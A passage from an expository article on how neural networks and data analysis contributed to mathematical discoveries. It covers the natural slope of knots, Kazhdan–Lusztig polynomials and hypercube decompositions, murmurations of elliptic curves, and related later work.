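### Why the slope and the signature are related

The proof uses a second way of computing the signature, due to Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland. It works with any surface that has the knot as its edge, even a one-sided surface such as a Möbius strip:

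σ(K) = σ(G) + e/2

G is a symmetric matrix of linking numbers, with one row for each independent loop on the surface. σ(G) is again the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. The number e measures how the surface twists around the knot at its edge.

The mathematicians choose a surface whose edge follows the curve λ − nμ on the torus, where n is the even integer nearest to the natural slope. This is as close as such an edge can get to the perpendicular path that defines the slope. For this surface e equals n, so 2σ(K) = 2σ(G) + n. Since n is within 1 of the slope, the difference between 2σ(K) and the slope, which the theorem bounds, is at most 2|σ(G)| + 1.

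It remains to bound σ(G) from above. Since σ(G) is at most the number of rows in the matrix, a surface with few independent loops is enough. The proof builds one by scattering points through the complement, spaced in proportion to the injectivity radius, and using them to divide it into tetrahedra. The points have non-overlapping balls around them, each with volume at least proportional to inj(K)³, so the number of points, and hence of tetrahedra, is at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³. The chosen edge crosses each line of the triangulation at most once, so the surface can pass through each tetrahedron in at most one triangle or square. The number of independent loops is therefore also at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³.

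The proof is not optimized to give a small constant. Its estimates allow at least 64 million tetrahedra around each point and about 7,800 points for every unit of vol(K)/inj(K)³. The formula sets c to twice the product of these numbers, or around 10¹². The theorem therefore establishes how the gap between slope and signature can grow, but the much closer agreement, with a constant near 0.3, is still supported only by computed examples.

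### What follows from the theorem

One application concerns Dehn surgery, which removes a tube around a knot and glues it back differently to make a new three-dimensional space. A fraction q/p describes the gluing. Most fractions produce another hyperbolic space, and topologists call the rest exceptional. Davies, Juhász and colleagues show that every exceptional fraction lies within 6/p of the negative of the natural slope. By the theorem, they must also lie in a limited interval around −2σ(K).

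The (−2, 3, 7)-pretzel knot, a well-known example with many exceptional surgeries, has signature −8 and slope about −18.2. Its exceptional fractions include 16, 17, 18, 37/2, 19 and 20. Both −2σ(K), which is 16, and minus the slope, which is about 18.2, lie in the same range. According to the paper, nobody seems to have noticed this pattern before.

The theorem also limits surfaces in four dimensions. Such a surface needs at least |σ|/2 holes, so replacing the signature with half the slope gives a minimum of

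|slope(K)|/4 − (c/4)·vol(K)/inj(K)³

This seems to be the first information about these surfaces that comes from hyperbolic geometry. The formula is useful for actual knots only if c is small, which it appears to be from the data.

A third result, which has no unknown constant, is that a two-sided surface in ordinary space with the knot K as its edge must have at least |slope(K)|/4π + 1/2 holes. The natural slope does not always improve on older methods. For the knot 12a52, it gives a minimum of 2 holes, but the signature already gives 4.

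### A second analysis with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

*KAN* (2024) returned to the problem with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. This network puts an adjustable curve on each connection and adds up the results, whereas a standard network uses weights and a fixed non-linear rule. In a small network, a person can inspect every curve and see which inputs matter without a separate attribution method.

| Model or formula | Inputs | Held-out accuracy |
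|---|---|---|
| Original network | All | 78.0% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network with one hidden unit | All 17 input numbers | 81.6% |
| The same design | λ, Re(μ), Im(μ) | 78.2% |
| Natural slope | λ, Re(μ), Im(μ) | 83.1% |
| Fitted ratio of polynomials | λ, Re(μ), Im(μ) | 82.8% |
| Shorter fitted ratio | λ, Re(μ) | 77.8% |
| Most complicated fitted formula | λ, Re(μ), Im(μ) | 84.0% |

The Kolmogorov–Arnold network had only about 200 adjustable constants. *KAN* gives the original network about 300,000, though three hidden layers of 300 units would have closer to 190,000. Either way, the original was much larger than necessary. A group at Georgia Tech found that an ordinary network with 60 constants reaches 80% accuracy, so the small size is not special to the new design. From the slope alone, Davies and colleagues got 78% and *KAN* reports 83.1%, so a difference of a few points between the two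 papers means little.

The new network did not produce the natural slope by itself. Its automatic formulas were either less accurate than the slope or far more complicated. Only when the researchers told it to look for a ratio of polynomials did it return something similar:

4.76·λ·Re(μ) / (3.09·Im(μ) + 6.05·Re(μ)² + 3.54·Im(μ)²)

The numerator has the right form, but the denominator has an extra term, and its two squared terms have different coefficients. Someone who did not know the geometry might have kept these untidy constants. The mathematicians had reason to prefer Re(λ/μ) because it describes a path on the torus, and that path later guided the proof.

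### Which input matters most

The two studies disagree about which input matters most. According to *KAN*, the original saliency scores ranked Im(μ) first, while its own network relied mainly on Re(μ). Re(μ) alone gave 65.0% accuracy, and Im(μ) alone gave 43.8%. *KAN* suggests that subtle choices in the algorithms could explain the disagreement.

The slope formula shows how easily saliency can vary. Its derivatives with respect to the two parts of μ are

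- for Re(μ): λ(Im(μ)² − Re(μ)²)/|μ|⁴
- for Im(μ): −2λ·Re(μ)·Im(μ)/|μ|⁴

At the figure-eight knot, the derivative with respect to Im(μ) is zero, so only Re(μ) seems to matter. At the stevedore knot, the derivative with respect to Im(μ) is almost three times the one for Re(μ). Since the same formula gives such different derivatives, an average over many knots depends on which knots are in the sample. This difference did no harm here because the mathematicians kept both parts of μ.

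### A search without a chosen target

*KAN* also tried to remove one human decision, the choice of the signature as the target. It treated the signature like the 17 other measurements and trained networks to distinguish real knots from fake ones made by shuffling the values of each measurement among the knots. To succeed, a network has to find a relationship between the measurements that holds for real knots but not for fake ones.

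Three relationships emerged from two hundred networks. The first was the link between the signature and the cusp. The second was a known inequality between the injectivity radius and the length of a short closed path. The third expressed the volume of the cusp as a product of two translations, which is true by definition. The paper gives Re(μ) as one of the factors, but this appears to be a slip, because the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, here λ·Im(μ), and Re(μ) is negative for many knots.

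According to the paper, none of these relationships was new, but the exercise shows that the method can recover known relationships from the table, including the one that Davies and colleagues found only after choosing a target.

### Later predictions from the same kind of data

*On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) trained networks on braid words, which list the crossings of a braid whose joined ends form the knot. A braid word completely determines the knot, and therefore its signature, but the networks predicted the signature with only about 70% accuracy. The original experiment reached 78% using three cusp measurements, which contain much less information about the knot. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the cusp measurements present the relevant information in a form that is easier to learn.

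*CVKAN* (2025) tested several Kolmogorov–Arnold network designs on predicting which of 14 possible signatures a knot has from 17 measurements. One with two hidden units and 4,526 adjustable constants reached 93.8% accuracy, well above the 78% to 83% that the natural slope achieves alone. The meridional and longitudinal translations were again the most relevant inputs. The measurements evidently contain information about the signature that the slope lacks, though the slope may have contained everything the 2021 network learned about it. Some of that extra information may come from short closed paths, which the refined theorem uses to correct the slope, because the length of one such path is among the measurements in the knot data.

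## Representation theory: Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials and hypercube decompositions

In the knot project, Davies and colleagues used attribution to choose among measurements that already had names. In their second project, they gave a network very large graphs, and nobody knew which features mattered. They wanted to know whether such a graph, without its labels, determines a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. The project led to a new concept, the hypercube decomposition, and a proved formula that uses it. *Towards Combinatorial Invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig Polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) gives the full mathematics.

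### Permutations, reflections and Bruhat intervals

The symmetric group S_N contains every permutation of the numbers from 1 to N. A reflection swaps two numbers in a permutation. The length of a permutation is the number of pairs in the wrong order. For example, 1324 has length 1 because only 3 and 2 are out of order, and 3412 has length 4 because 3 and 4 both come before 1 and 2.

The Bruhat graph has a node for every permutation and an arrow between any two that differ by a single swap. The arrow points from the longer permutation to the shorter. A permutation x lies below y if some path of arrows leads from y to x. The Bruhat interval from x to y contains every permutation on such a path and all the arrows between them.

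The interval from 1324 to 3412 in S4 has ten permutations.

| Length | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3412 |
| 3 | 1432, 2413, 3142, 3214 |
| 2 | 1342, 1423, 2314, 3124 |
| 1 | 1324 |

The top permutation has arrows to all four permutations of length 3. Each of those has arrows to two permutations of length 2, and each permutation of length 2 has one arrow to 1324. Mathematicians call this graph the 4-crown.

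### The polynomials and the conjecture

In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig assigned a polynomial in a variable q to every pair of permutations x and y with x below y. In several important cases these polynomials govern the structure of irreducible representations, the building blocks of all linear symmetries.

Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials are defined by a recurrence that starts from the permutation 123…N and works outwards by swapping neighbours. Each step may need any polynomial from an earlier step. A computer with enough memory can calculate billions of these polynomials, but the recurrence gives little insight into their properties. According to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, the positivity conjecture of 1979, that no coefficient is negative, was not proved until 2014, by Ben Elias and Geordie Williamson.

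Two known facts nearly settle the polynomial of the 4-crown. First, the polynomial is 1 exactly when every node in the interval touches the same number of arrows. In the 4-crown, the top and bottom nodes touch four arrows and the others touch three, so the polynomial is not 1. Second, its degree is at most (ℓ − 1)/2, where ℓ is the difference in length between y and x. Here ℓ is 3, so the degree is at most 1. The polynomial is 1 + q. Larger intervals can have more complicated polynomials. For example, the interval from 132546 to 345612 in S6 gives 1 + 3q + q².

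In the 1980s, Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval, meaning its graph without the permutations on the nodes or the swaps on the arrows. S4 contains a second 4-crown, from 2143 to 4231, and its polynomial is also 1 + q, as the conjecture requires. By 2021, mathematicians had proved the conjecture for intervals that start at 123…N and for a few other special cases.

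This example conflicts with a statement by Davies and colleagues, who write in their methods section that S5 is the first symmetric group with an interval whose polynomial is not 1. Blundell and colleagues, all five of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, describe the 4-crown in S4 as the first non-trivial example and calculate its polynomial as 1 + q. Neither paper explains the difference. Blundell and colleagues number from 0, so they write the interval as running from 0213 to 2301, but these are still permutations of four numbers, so the mention of S5 appears to be a slip. It does not affect the experiment, which used much larger groups.

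### Training on unlabelled graphs

S9 alone has many billions of intervals, and most of their polynomials are small and repetitive. Davies and colleagues used known equivalences to reduce the intervals to about 2.9 million. They then kept one interval for each distinct polynomial among graphs with the same number of nodes. They trained the network on 80% of the remaining 24,322 graphs and tested it on the other 20%. Since no two graphs of the same size had the same polynomial, the network could not correctly predict whole polynomials just from graph size.

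Davies and colleagues gave the network only two numbers for each node, its counts of incoming and outgoing arrows. They used a message-passing network, which stored a list of 128 numbers for each node. At each step, the network updated a node's list using the lists of its neighbours, following arrows in both directions. After four steps, a node's list could depend on anything up to four arrows away. They chose this design because it resembles known algorithms for calculating the polynomials from labelled intervals. They treated each coefficient as a separate classification problem.

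According to Davis, held-out accuracy ranged from 63% to 98% across the four coefficients. The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the intervals, and one of these, a subgraph suggested by earlier mathematical work, raised the range to 95.6% to 99%. This was a version of the sufficiency test, since the improvement suggested that the subgraph contains nearly everything needed to find the polynomial.

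These percentages are hard to interpret because large coefficients are rare, so always guessing the most common value might already be accurate for some coefficients. Davis also says that the better input cut the error rate to about a fortieth. That is at the edge of what his ranges allow, since the largest possible fall is from 37% to 1%. For the coefficient that was hardest to predict from the subgraph, the error was still 4.4%.

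### The arrows that stood out

Davies and colleagues then used gradient saliency to identify salient subgraphs (the highest-scoring nodes and the arrows between them). They restored the labels they had withheld from the network and counted how many arrows stood for each kind of swap.

A simple reflection swaps two consecutive numbers, such as 3 and 4. An extremal reflection swaps the smallest or largest number with another, such as 1 and 3. The researchers trained the network ten times and compared the resulting proportions with those in ten random samples of the same size from the dataset.

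| Type of swap | In the salient subgraphs | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Less common than expected | 25.7 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extremal | More common than expected | −13.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Other | Slightly more common than expected | −3.2 | 0.01 |

The p-values show that the pattern was not an accident of one training run, but not that extremal swaps cause anything or that the pattern would hold for a different collection of intervals. The excess of extremal swaps appeared when the network predicted the coefficients of q³ and q⁴, the ones mathematicians understand least.

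The definition of the polynomials treats simple swaps specially, so a difference between them and the other swaps was unsurprising. Extremal swaps have no such role, and the mathematicians could not at first see why they should matter. The network could not have recovered the labels from the unlabelled graph, which does not determine them.

### From extremal swaps to hypercubes

Blundell and colleagues write that this result first led them to look at a part of the interval they call L. It contains every permutation in which the smallest number is in the same place as in x. The arrows that connect L to the rest of the interval are therefore exactly the ones that move the smallest number.

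In the running example, x is 1324, so L contains the four permutations that begin with 1: 1324, 1342, 1423 and 1432. Deleting the 1 and renumbering gives 213, 231, 312 and 321, which form an interval in S3. This reduces part of the problem to a smaller symmetric group.

Two arrows lead to 1324 from outside L, one from 2314 (by swapping 1 and 2) and one from 3124 (by swapping 1 and 3). Both 2314 and 3124 lie directly below 3214, so the four nodes 1324, 2314, 3124 and 3214 form a square, which is a hypercube of dimension two. A hypercube of dimension d has one node for every subset of d items, and an arrow wherever removing one item turns one subset into another.

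The mathematicians noticed that the arrows into L always fit together in this way. They then described the pattern without mentioning permutations. A part J of an interval from x to y is a hypercube decomposition if it meets three conditions:

- J consists of some node z other than y, and everything below z in the interval.
- Whenever J contains two arrows of a four-node diamond that share a node, it contains the whole diamond.
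- At every node of J, consider the arrows that arrive from outside J. Any set of them whose starting points are incomparable, meaning that none lies below another, must span exactly one hypercube.

These conditions can be checked on an unlabelled graph, so the concept is precise. The clue from saliency was about labels, which can't be used under the conjecture. The mathematicians themselves worked out how to get from the labelled set L to the unlabelled definition of J.

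### The formula, worked through

The formula calculates a modified polynomial, from which one can recover the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial P:

D(q) = (P(q) − q^ℓ · P(1/q)) / (1 − q)

Blundell and colleagues call D the q-derivative of P. They prove that, when J is L,

D = inductive piece + hypercube piece

Both pieces depend only on polynomials for smaller intervals inside the original one, whereas the older recurrence may need polynomials for permutations outside the interval.

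For the hypercube piece, take every non-empty set I of arrows that arrive at x from outside J. The arrows in I lead to a node θ(I), which in the simplest case is the top of the hypercube that they span. (If some of the starting points lie below others, only the highest ones count.) Then add up

(q − 1)^(|I| − 1) · P(θ(I), y)

where |I| is the number of arrows in I and P(θ(I), y) is the polynomial for the interval from θ(I) to y. Finally, replace q with 1/q and multiply by q^(ℓ − 1).

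In the running example, all the smaller polynomials are 1. The two single arrows contribute 1 each, and the pair, whose square has 3214 at its top, contributes q − 1. The total is 1 + q. Replacing q with 1/q and multiplying by q² gives q + q².

To compute the inductive piece, one lists the polynomials P(v, y) for all v in J except x, then writes this list as a combination of the lists for smaller intervals ending inside J. In the example, the list for 1342, 1423 and 1432 is (1, 1, 1). This is the same as the list for intervals that end at 1432, so the combination has one term. The inductive piece is then the q-derivative for the interval from 1324 to 1432. That interval has ℓ = 2 and polynomial 1, which gives (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q.

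Adding the two pieces gives

D = (1 + q) + (q + q²) = 1 + 2q + q²

Multiplying by 1 − q gives 1 + q − q² − q³, and keeping the terms of degree at most (ℓ − 1)/2 = 1 recovers P = 1 + q.

This calculation is much harder than necessary for a graph with ten nodes, but the same steps work for every interval in every symmetric group. The proof uses the geometry of Schubert varieties, which are curved spaces attached to permutations, and does not refer to the network.

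### The conjecture that any decomposition works

The theorem does not prove combinatorial invariance, because finding L requires the labels. But an interval often has other hypercube decompositions, and the formula still gave the right answer when the researchers tried it on those. They therefore conjectured that it works for every hypercube decomposition.

This would settle combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. Every interval has at least one decomposition, L, so someone with an unlabelled graph could search for any J that meets the three conditions and apply the formula without knowing whether J is L.

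Davies and colleagues checked the conjecture on all roughly 3 million intervals in groups up to S7, and on more than 130,000 intervals of different shapes from S8 and S9. By the time Blundell and colleagues published, the number checked in S8 and S9 had passed a million. They tested every hypercube decomposition of each interval, so these checks are much stronger evidence than the network's accuracy. A single failure would have refuted the conjecture, whereas a network that is right 99% of the time can miss rare exceptions.

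A finite search can still miss a counterexample in a larger group, just as specially constructed knots turned out to be counterexamples to the first knot conjectures. Blundell and colleagues outline a possible proof, but it would need one of two technical properties of certain cohomology groups (algebraic descriptions of the shape of a space), and they prove neither.

The formula cannot solve the problem for all Coxeter groups, the wider family of reflection groups that includes the symmetric groups. For example, the symmetry group of the icosahedron contains an interval called the 5-crown, which has five nodes on each of its middle levels instead of four and has no hypercube decomposition.

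### What other mathematicians did with the concept

Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved that the formula gives the right answer for any hypercube decomposition of an interval that starts at 123…N. Combinatorial invariance was already known for these intervals, but no one had proved the stronger conjecture for any non-trivial class before. They also proved logical connections between the formula and several other recurrences that use hypercube decompositions. In separate work, they also proved combinatorial invariance for elementary intervals in symmetric groups.

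Another approach breaks intervals into smaller parts. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups* (Esposito, Marietti and Stella, 2025) studies the paths from the bottom of an interval to the top. A flip changes only one intermediate node of a path. Two paths are in the same flip class if a sequence of flips turns one into the other. The 4-crown has eight paths of three steps, all in the same flip class. Each two-step stretch of these paths has exactly one alternative, so there is only one way to flip it.

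These classes matter because of a related family, the R̃-polynomials, for which combinatorial invariance is an equivalent problem. To calculate one, mathematicians put the swaps in a suitable order and count the paths whose swaps appear in increasing order. With the order 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, only one of the eight paths qualifies:

1324 → 2314 → 3214 → 3412

In the flip version of the conjecture, the shape of each flip class determines its number of increasing paths. Esposito and colleagues proved combinatorial invariance for all coefficients of the R̃-polynomials below q⁸ in symmetric groups and below q⁷ in Weyl groups, a larger family of Coxeter groups.

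*Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) explains that, as a result, the full conjecture holds for intervals with ℓ up to 10 in symmetric groups and up to 8 in Weyl groups. It also studies a new conjecture about hypercube decompositions that would also imply combinatorial invariance. The paper proves this conjecture for intervals whose only decompositions are the standard ones, which come from the labels in the way that L does. Much as in 2022, the remaining difficulty is that a decomposition found without the labels may not be standard.

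*Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Barkley, Gaetz and Lam, 2026) proves that the shape of the interval determines the coefficient of q for every Coxeter group, and that the full conjecture holds for ℓ up to 6. For an interval as short as the 4-crown, the polynomial has constant term 1 and degree at most 1, so the coefficient of q is the only unknown. For longer intervals, the polynomial can include higher powers of q, and the first result does not cover their coefficients.

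Some progress has also come from methods older than the hypercube. A special matching pairs each node of an interval with one directly above or below it, subject to a rule about order, and can be used to calculate the polynomials. The 4-crown has no special matching. Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A Simple Classification of the Special Matchings in the Symmetric Group*, handle such intervals by extending them downwards until a matching exists, using only the interval's unlabelled shape. Their algorithm covers every symmetric-group interval whose bottom permutation has length 0 or 1, including the one from 1324 to 3412.

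Mathematicians now use the hypercube decomposition without needing the network, although it is only one of several tools. None of these papers proves that the 2022 formula works for every decomposition.

### OpenAI's claimed proof

One of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 is titled *Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*. Caselli and Marietti report that it claims to prove the conjecture, and they treat "the eventual status of the claimed proof" as open. In November, *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) used similar wording and added that the flip version of the conjecture was still unsettled. Both groups work on this problem, and neither endorses the proof or reports an error in it when mentioning the manuscript.

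Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the whole release have a version in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. These figures do not show whether the manuscript on combinatorial invariance was among those formalised, revised or withdrawn.

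Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results in the release to be correct or repairable, but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a checking program from Liu's own group found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Neither assessment settles whether this proof is correct, so for now it is best treated as an unconfirmed claim.

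It is also unclear whether the proof uses hypercube decompositions, since neither group of specialists describes the proof's method. If the proof is correct and uses the formula of Blundell and colleagues, that would make their 2021 experiment central to the solution. A correct proof by a different method would establish combinatorial invariance but leave open the stronger conjecture that the formula works for every decomposition.

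The way mathematicians use AI on this problem has changed since 2021. The network's output then was a set of scores, and the mathematicians had to work out what those scores might mean. More recently, Esposito and colleagues disclose that two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, suggested both the statement and the proof of one theorem in their paper.

### How much the network contributed

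Davis judged the two projects differently in his 2021 review. He thought the network played a small part in the knot project, and he saw little reason to use one with about 200,000 parameters on twelve measurements, only three of which mattered.

He says this objection does not apply to the permutations. The graphs have an enormous number of features and a complicated relation to the polynomials, so he accepts that the network had a much larger role there and that saliency gave the mathematicians information they had not anticipated. But he points out that they needed expert knowledge at almost every stage: to design the network, select the data, choose which inputs to try, interpret the salient arrows and prove the theorem.

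Davis also warns that even the mathematicians had an incentive to emphasise the network's part, because the work became famous for involving AI. He assumes that their description of what happened is accurate, but objects to the phrase "guiding intuition". In his view, the mathematicians learned from the network only that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of cases and depends mostly on certain features, which is not what a teacher would tell students to help them grasp an idea.

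His alternative description is that deep learning mainly rules conjectures out. This fits the search for a good way to present the intervals, where accuracy separated promising inputs from poor ones. It fits the extremal swaps much less well, because nobody had a conjecture about them to rule out, and the observation led the mathematicians to form a new one.

Williamson's paper with Blundell and colleagues supports this reading. They write that they discovered the formula while trying to understand the trained models, and that saliency first led them to consider L. They have a stake in the work, but they specify which result prompted which step, and their account agrees with Davis's own reconstruction. It also gives the network a modest role, because the models helped identify certain arrows, but the mathematicians still had to see the hypercubes and find the formula.

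Nobody knows whether they would have found L without the network. Its definition is short, and fixing the position of one number is a natural way to pass from S_N to S_(N−1), but the conjecture had been open for about 40 years. Davis also worried, more generally, that the history of AI includes impressive successes that nobody managed to repeat on a second task, and a single case cannot settle that concern.

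## Further mathematical cases, and language models that run the procedure

Since 2021, other groups have trained models on mathematical data and found a pattern in elliptic curves and a criterion for sorting certain directed graphs. A third finding, an approximate formula for the volume around a knot, dates from about the same time as the DeepMind work. Researchers used the trained model very differently in each case.

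### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know its rational solutions, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. The curve's rank is 0 if it has finitely many rational solutions. Otherwise the rank is positive and measures roughly how large the set of solutions is. No known algorithm computes the rank of every elliptic curve.

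Counting solutions modulo a prime p is much easier, because the two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by p. For the curve above and p = 11, x = 7 and y = 2 is a solution, because the two sides are 336 and 6, which both leave remainder 6. The Frobenius trace a_p is p minus the number of solutions. This curve has 16 solutions modulo 11, so its trace there is −5. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo primes, and therefore lower traces.

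He, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, described each curve by its traces at the first 1,000 primes. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each trace by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With 20,000 curves of each rank, it distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96% accuracy and rank 0 from rank 2 with 99.6%. Experts had objected to their earlier work that a classifier might separate ranks 0 and 1 just by detecting whether the rank is odd or even. That can't explain the second result, because 0 and 2 are both even.

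These classifiers showed that the traces contain information about the rank, but the new pattern came from principal component analysis, which finds, without using the ranks, the weighted sums of the inputs that vary most across a dataset. The researchers first applied it to 36,000 curves whose conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, was between 10,000 and 40,000. The first component separated the ranks, and most of its weight was on the first hundred or so primes. When they then used only curves of rank 0 and 1 with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, the weights, plotted in order of the primes, formed a smooth, decaying wave.

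This led them to plot a simple average:

f_r(n) = the mean of a_p at the n-th prime, over all curves of rank r in the conductor range

They counted each set of curves that share all their traces as a single curve. For 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1, the averages swing above and below zero, and the two waves roughly mirror each other. The researchers named the pattern after murmurations, the shifting flocks of starlings.

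Anyone with the database could have drawn this plot without training a model. In *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the discoverers attribute the finding to exploratory data analysis and say the key step was choosing how to represent and average the data. *Mathematical Data Science* (2025), which one of them co-wrote, also describes a move from classifying ranks to looking for structure without labels. The model that exposed the wave was therefore a linear summary of the data, not a neural network, and it was not trained to predict anything.

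Using neural networks might even have made murmurations harder to find. Yang-Hui He and colleagues report that saliency curves and convolutional filters do detect them, but that the results are dominated by Mestre–Nagao sums, classical combinations of traces that number theorists already knew to correlate with rank. A researcher who trusted the highest scores could have rediscovered these sums and missed the murmurations.

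Mathematicians have also used plots, without a neural network, to form conjectures about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. In *Big Data Approach to Kazhdan-Lusztig Polynomials*, Lacabanne, Tubbenhauer and Vaz (2024) examined these polynomials for symmetric groups up to S11. They found that the coefficients nearly always rise to a single peak and then fall, and conjectured that the largest coefficients grow faster than exponentially with the size of the group.

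Murmurations have been harder to explain than the natural slope. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved that a corresponding pattern exists for modular forms, a larger family of functions that includes one for each elliptic curve, with curves that have the same traces sharing a function. The bibliography of *How Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius* (2026) lists papers on murmurations in several other families, including Dirichlet characters and Maass forms. The pattern has prompted new theorems, but its meaning is still under investigation, according to He and colleagues.

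The choice of average still matters in this later work. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) explains that the waves are no longer visible when mathematicians group curves by height, which measures the size of the numbers in their equations. They reappear if one averages each curve's traces over a range of primes before averaging over curves. According to the paper, the sign of the wave should depend only on whether the rank is odd or even. Parity therefore seems central to the murmurations, although it could not explain all of the classifiers' success.

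### An approximate formula for hyperbolic volume

*(K)not machine learning* (Craven, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that tested how closely a neural network could predict a knot's hyperbolic volume from its Jones polynomial. The Jones polynomial alone does not determine the volume, since some knots with the same Jones polynomial have different volumes. This is consistent with the volume conjecture, which concerns a whole family of polynomials.

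The data covered 313,209 hyperbolic knots with up to 15 crossings. For each knot, it included up to 16 coefficients of the Jones polynomial, plus the polynomial's highest and lowest degrees. A network with two hidden layers of about 100 units each, trained on a tenth of the knots, predicted the volume with a mean error of 2.45%. Knots that share a Jones polynomial but not a volume differ in volume by about 2.83%, so the network had little room to improve.

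The degrees turned out to be unnecessary. Without them, the coefficients determine the polynomial J(q) only up to multiplication by a power of q. When q is a complex number on the unit circle, that power has absolute value 1, so the coefficients still determine |J(q)|. The researchers trained another network on values of the polynomial at points on the circle. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the highest score to the point e^(3πi/4), which is 135 degrees round from 1. They then fitted a formula that uses this point alone:

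vol(K) ≈ 6.20 · log(|J(e^(3πi/4))| + 6.77) − 0.94

Its mean error is 2.86% on 1,701,903 hyperbolic knots with up to 16 crossings, compared with about 12% when every knot is assigned the average volume. Attribution therefore helped reduce 18 inputs to one number with little loss of accuracy.

The formula can be badly wrong for individual knots. The Jones polynomial of the figure-eight knot is q² − q + 1 − q⁻¹ + q⁻², which equals 1 + √2 at the chosen point. The formula then gives a volume of about 12.8, but the true volume is about 2.03. The formula can never give a volume below about 10.9, because the number inside the logarithm is at least 6.77. Such small volumes are too rare in the census to affect the mean error much.

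Nobody has turned this formula into a theorem like the one for the natural slope, but Craven and colleagues offer an explanation from physics. In Chern–Simons theory, a quantum field theory that can be used to define the Jones polynomial, each point on the circle corresponds to a number k, called the level. Normally k is a whole number, but the point at 135 degrees corresponds to k = 2/3. When physicists extend the theory to fractional levels, some knots acquire an extra term that contains the volume. The fit improves as the share of knots with this term rises, and the error jumps at k = 1, where the term is absent. This gives a reason for choosing that point but does not limit the formula's error.

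A related experiment in the same review shows that a large sample can mislead. The knight move conjecture predicts a particular relation between two other knot invariants. All 535,239 knots in the dataset satisfied it, even though mathematicians had already proved it false.

### Sorting quivers with a graph network

A quiver is a collection of nodes joined by arrows. Mutation at a node k adds an arrow from i to j for every path i → k → j, then reverses all the arrows that touch k, and finally deletes any pairs of arrows that run in opposite directions between the same two nodes.

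For example, mutating 1 → 2 → 3 at node 2 adds an arrow from 1 to 3 and reverses the other two, which gives a triangle whose arrows form a cycle. Mutating at node 2 again restores the line. Two quivers belong to the same mutation class if some sequence of mutations turns one into the other. The line and the triangle are in the same class, but reversing one arrow of the triangle takes it out of that class. It can be hard to tell whether two large quivers are in the same class, because there are so many sequences to try.

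In *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2025), Jesse He, Helen Jenne, Henry Kvinge and colleagues trained a graph neural network to recognise mutation classes of quivers. They used explanation methods to find the parts of each quiver that the network's answers depended on, and from these they worked out and proved a criterion for the type D̃ family. The criterion lets a mathematician inspect a quiver directly instead of searching through mutations. The network's hidden activations also reflected a known classification of a simpler family, type D, although the researchers had not trained it to learn that classification.

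This resembles the work on Bruhat intervals, in which a network also took whole graphs as input and people turned the highlighted parts into a definition. The quiver paper describes its criterion as an independent discovery, which is a weaker claim than saying it was the first.

### Networks whose whole algorithm people have worked out

In all these cases, people learned which features of the data mattered without learning how the model computed its answers. For a few small networks, researchers have worked out nearly the whole computation. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in language models. Their network added two numbers and gave the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, which is called addition modulo 113.

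The network had turned addition into rotation. It represented each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few frequencies k. These waves are the components of a Fourier transform. To add two angles, it used the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

together with the matching identity for sines. It then scored every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

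which equals 1 only when c is the correct remainder. With k = 1 alone, the two neighbouring answers would still score 0.998. Adding the scores for several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more clearly.

This account is far more complete than a list of important inputs, and researchers could test it by removing particular frequencies. The analysis taught people something new about the network without adding to their knowledge of arithmetic, because mathematicians already understood addition, and the Fourier transform and the identities are centuries old.

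*Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026) reports a partial exception. A Dyck path has equal numbers of up-steps and down-steps and never falls below its starting height. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another of the same length, and explains why two different formulas in combinatorics give the same polynomials. The researchers trained networks on this known map, then reduced the design to one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head. They trained this small network, with 339,716 parameters, on the 742,900 paths with 13 up-steps.

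Attention weights show which input steps the network uses as it produces each output step. They were largest at high points of the path, then often shifted to the following down-steps, and were zero on up-steps. Blocking attention to the up-steps barely reduced accuracy. A linear probe, a simple model trained on the network's activations, recovered the path's heights with 84% accuracy.

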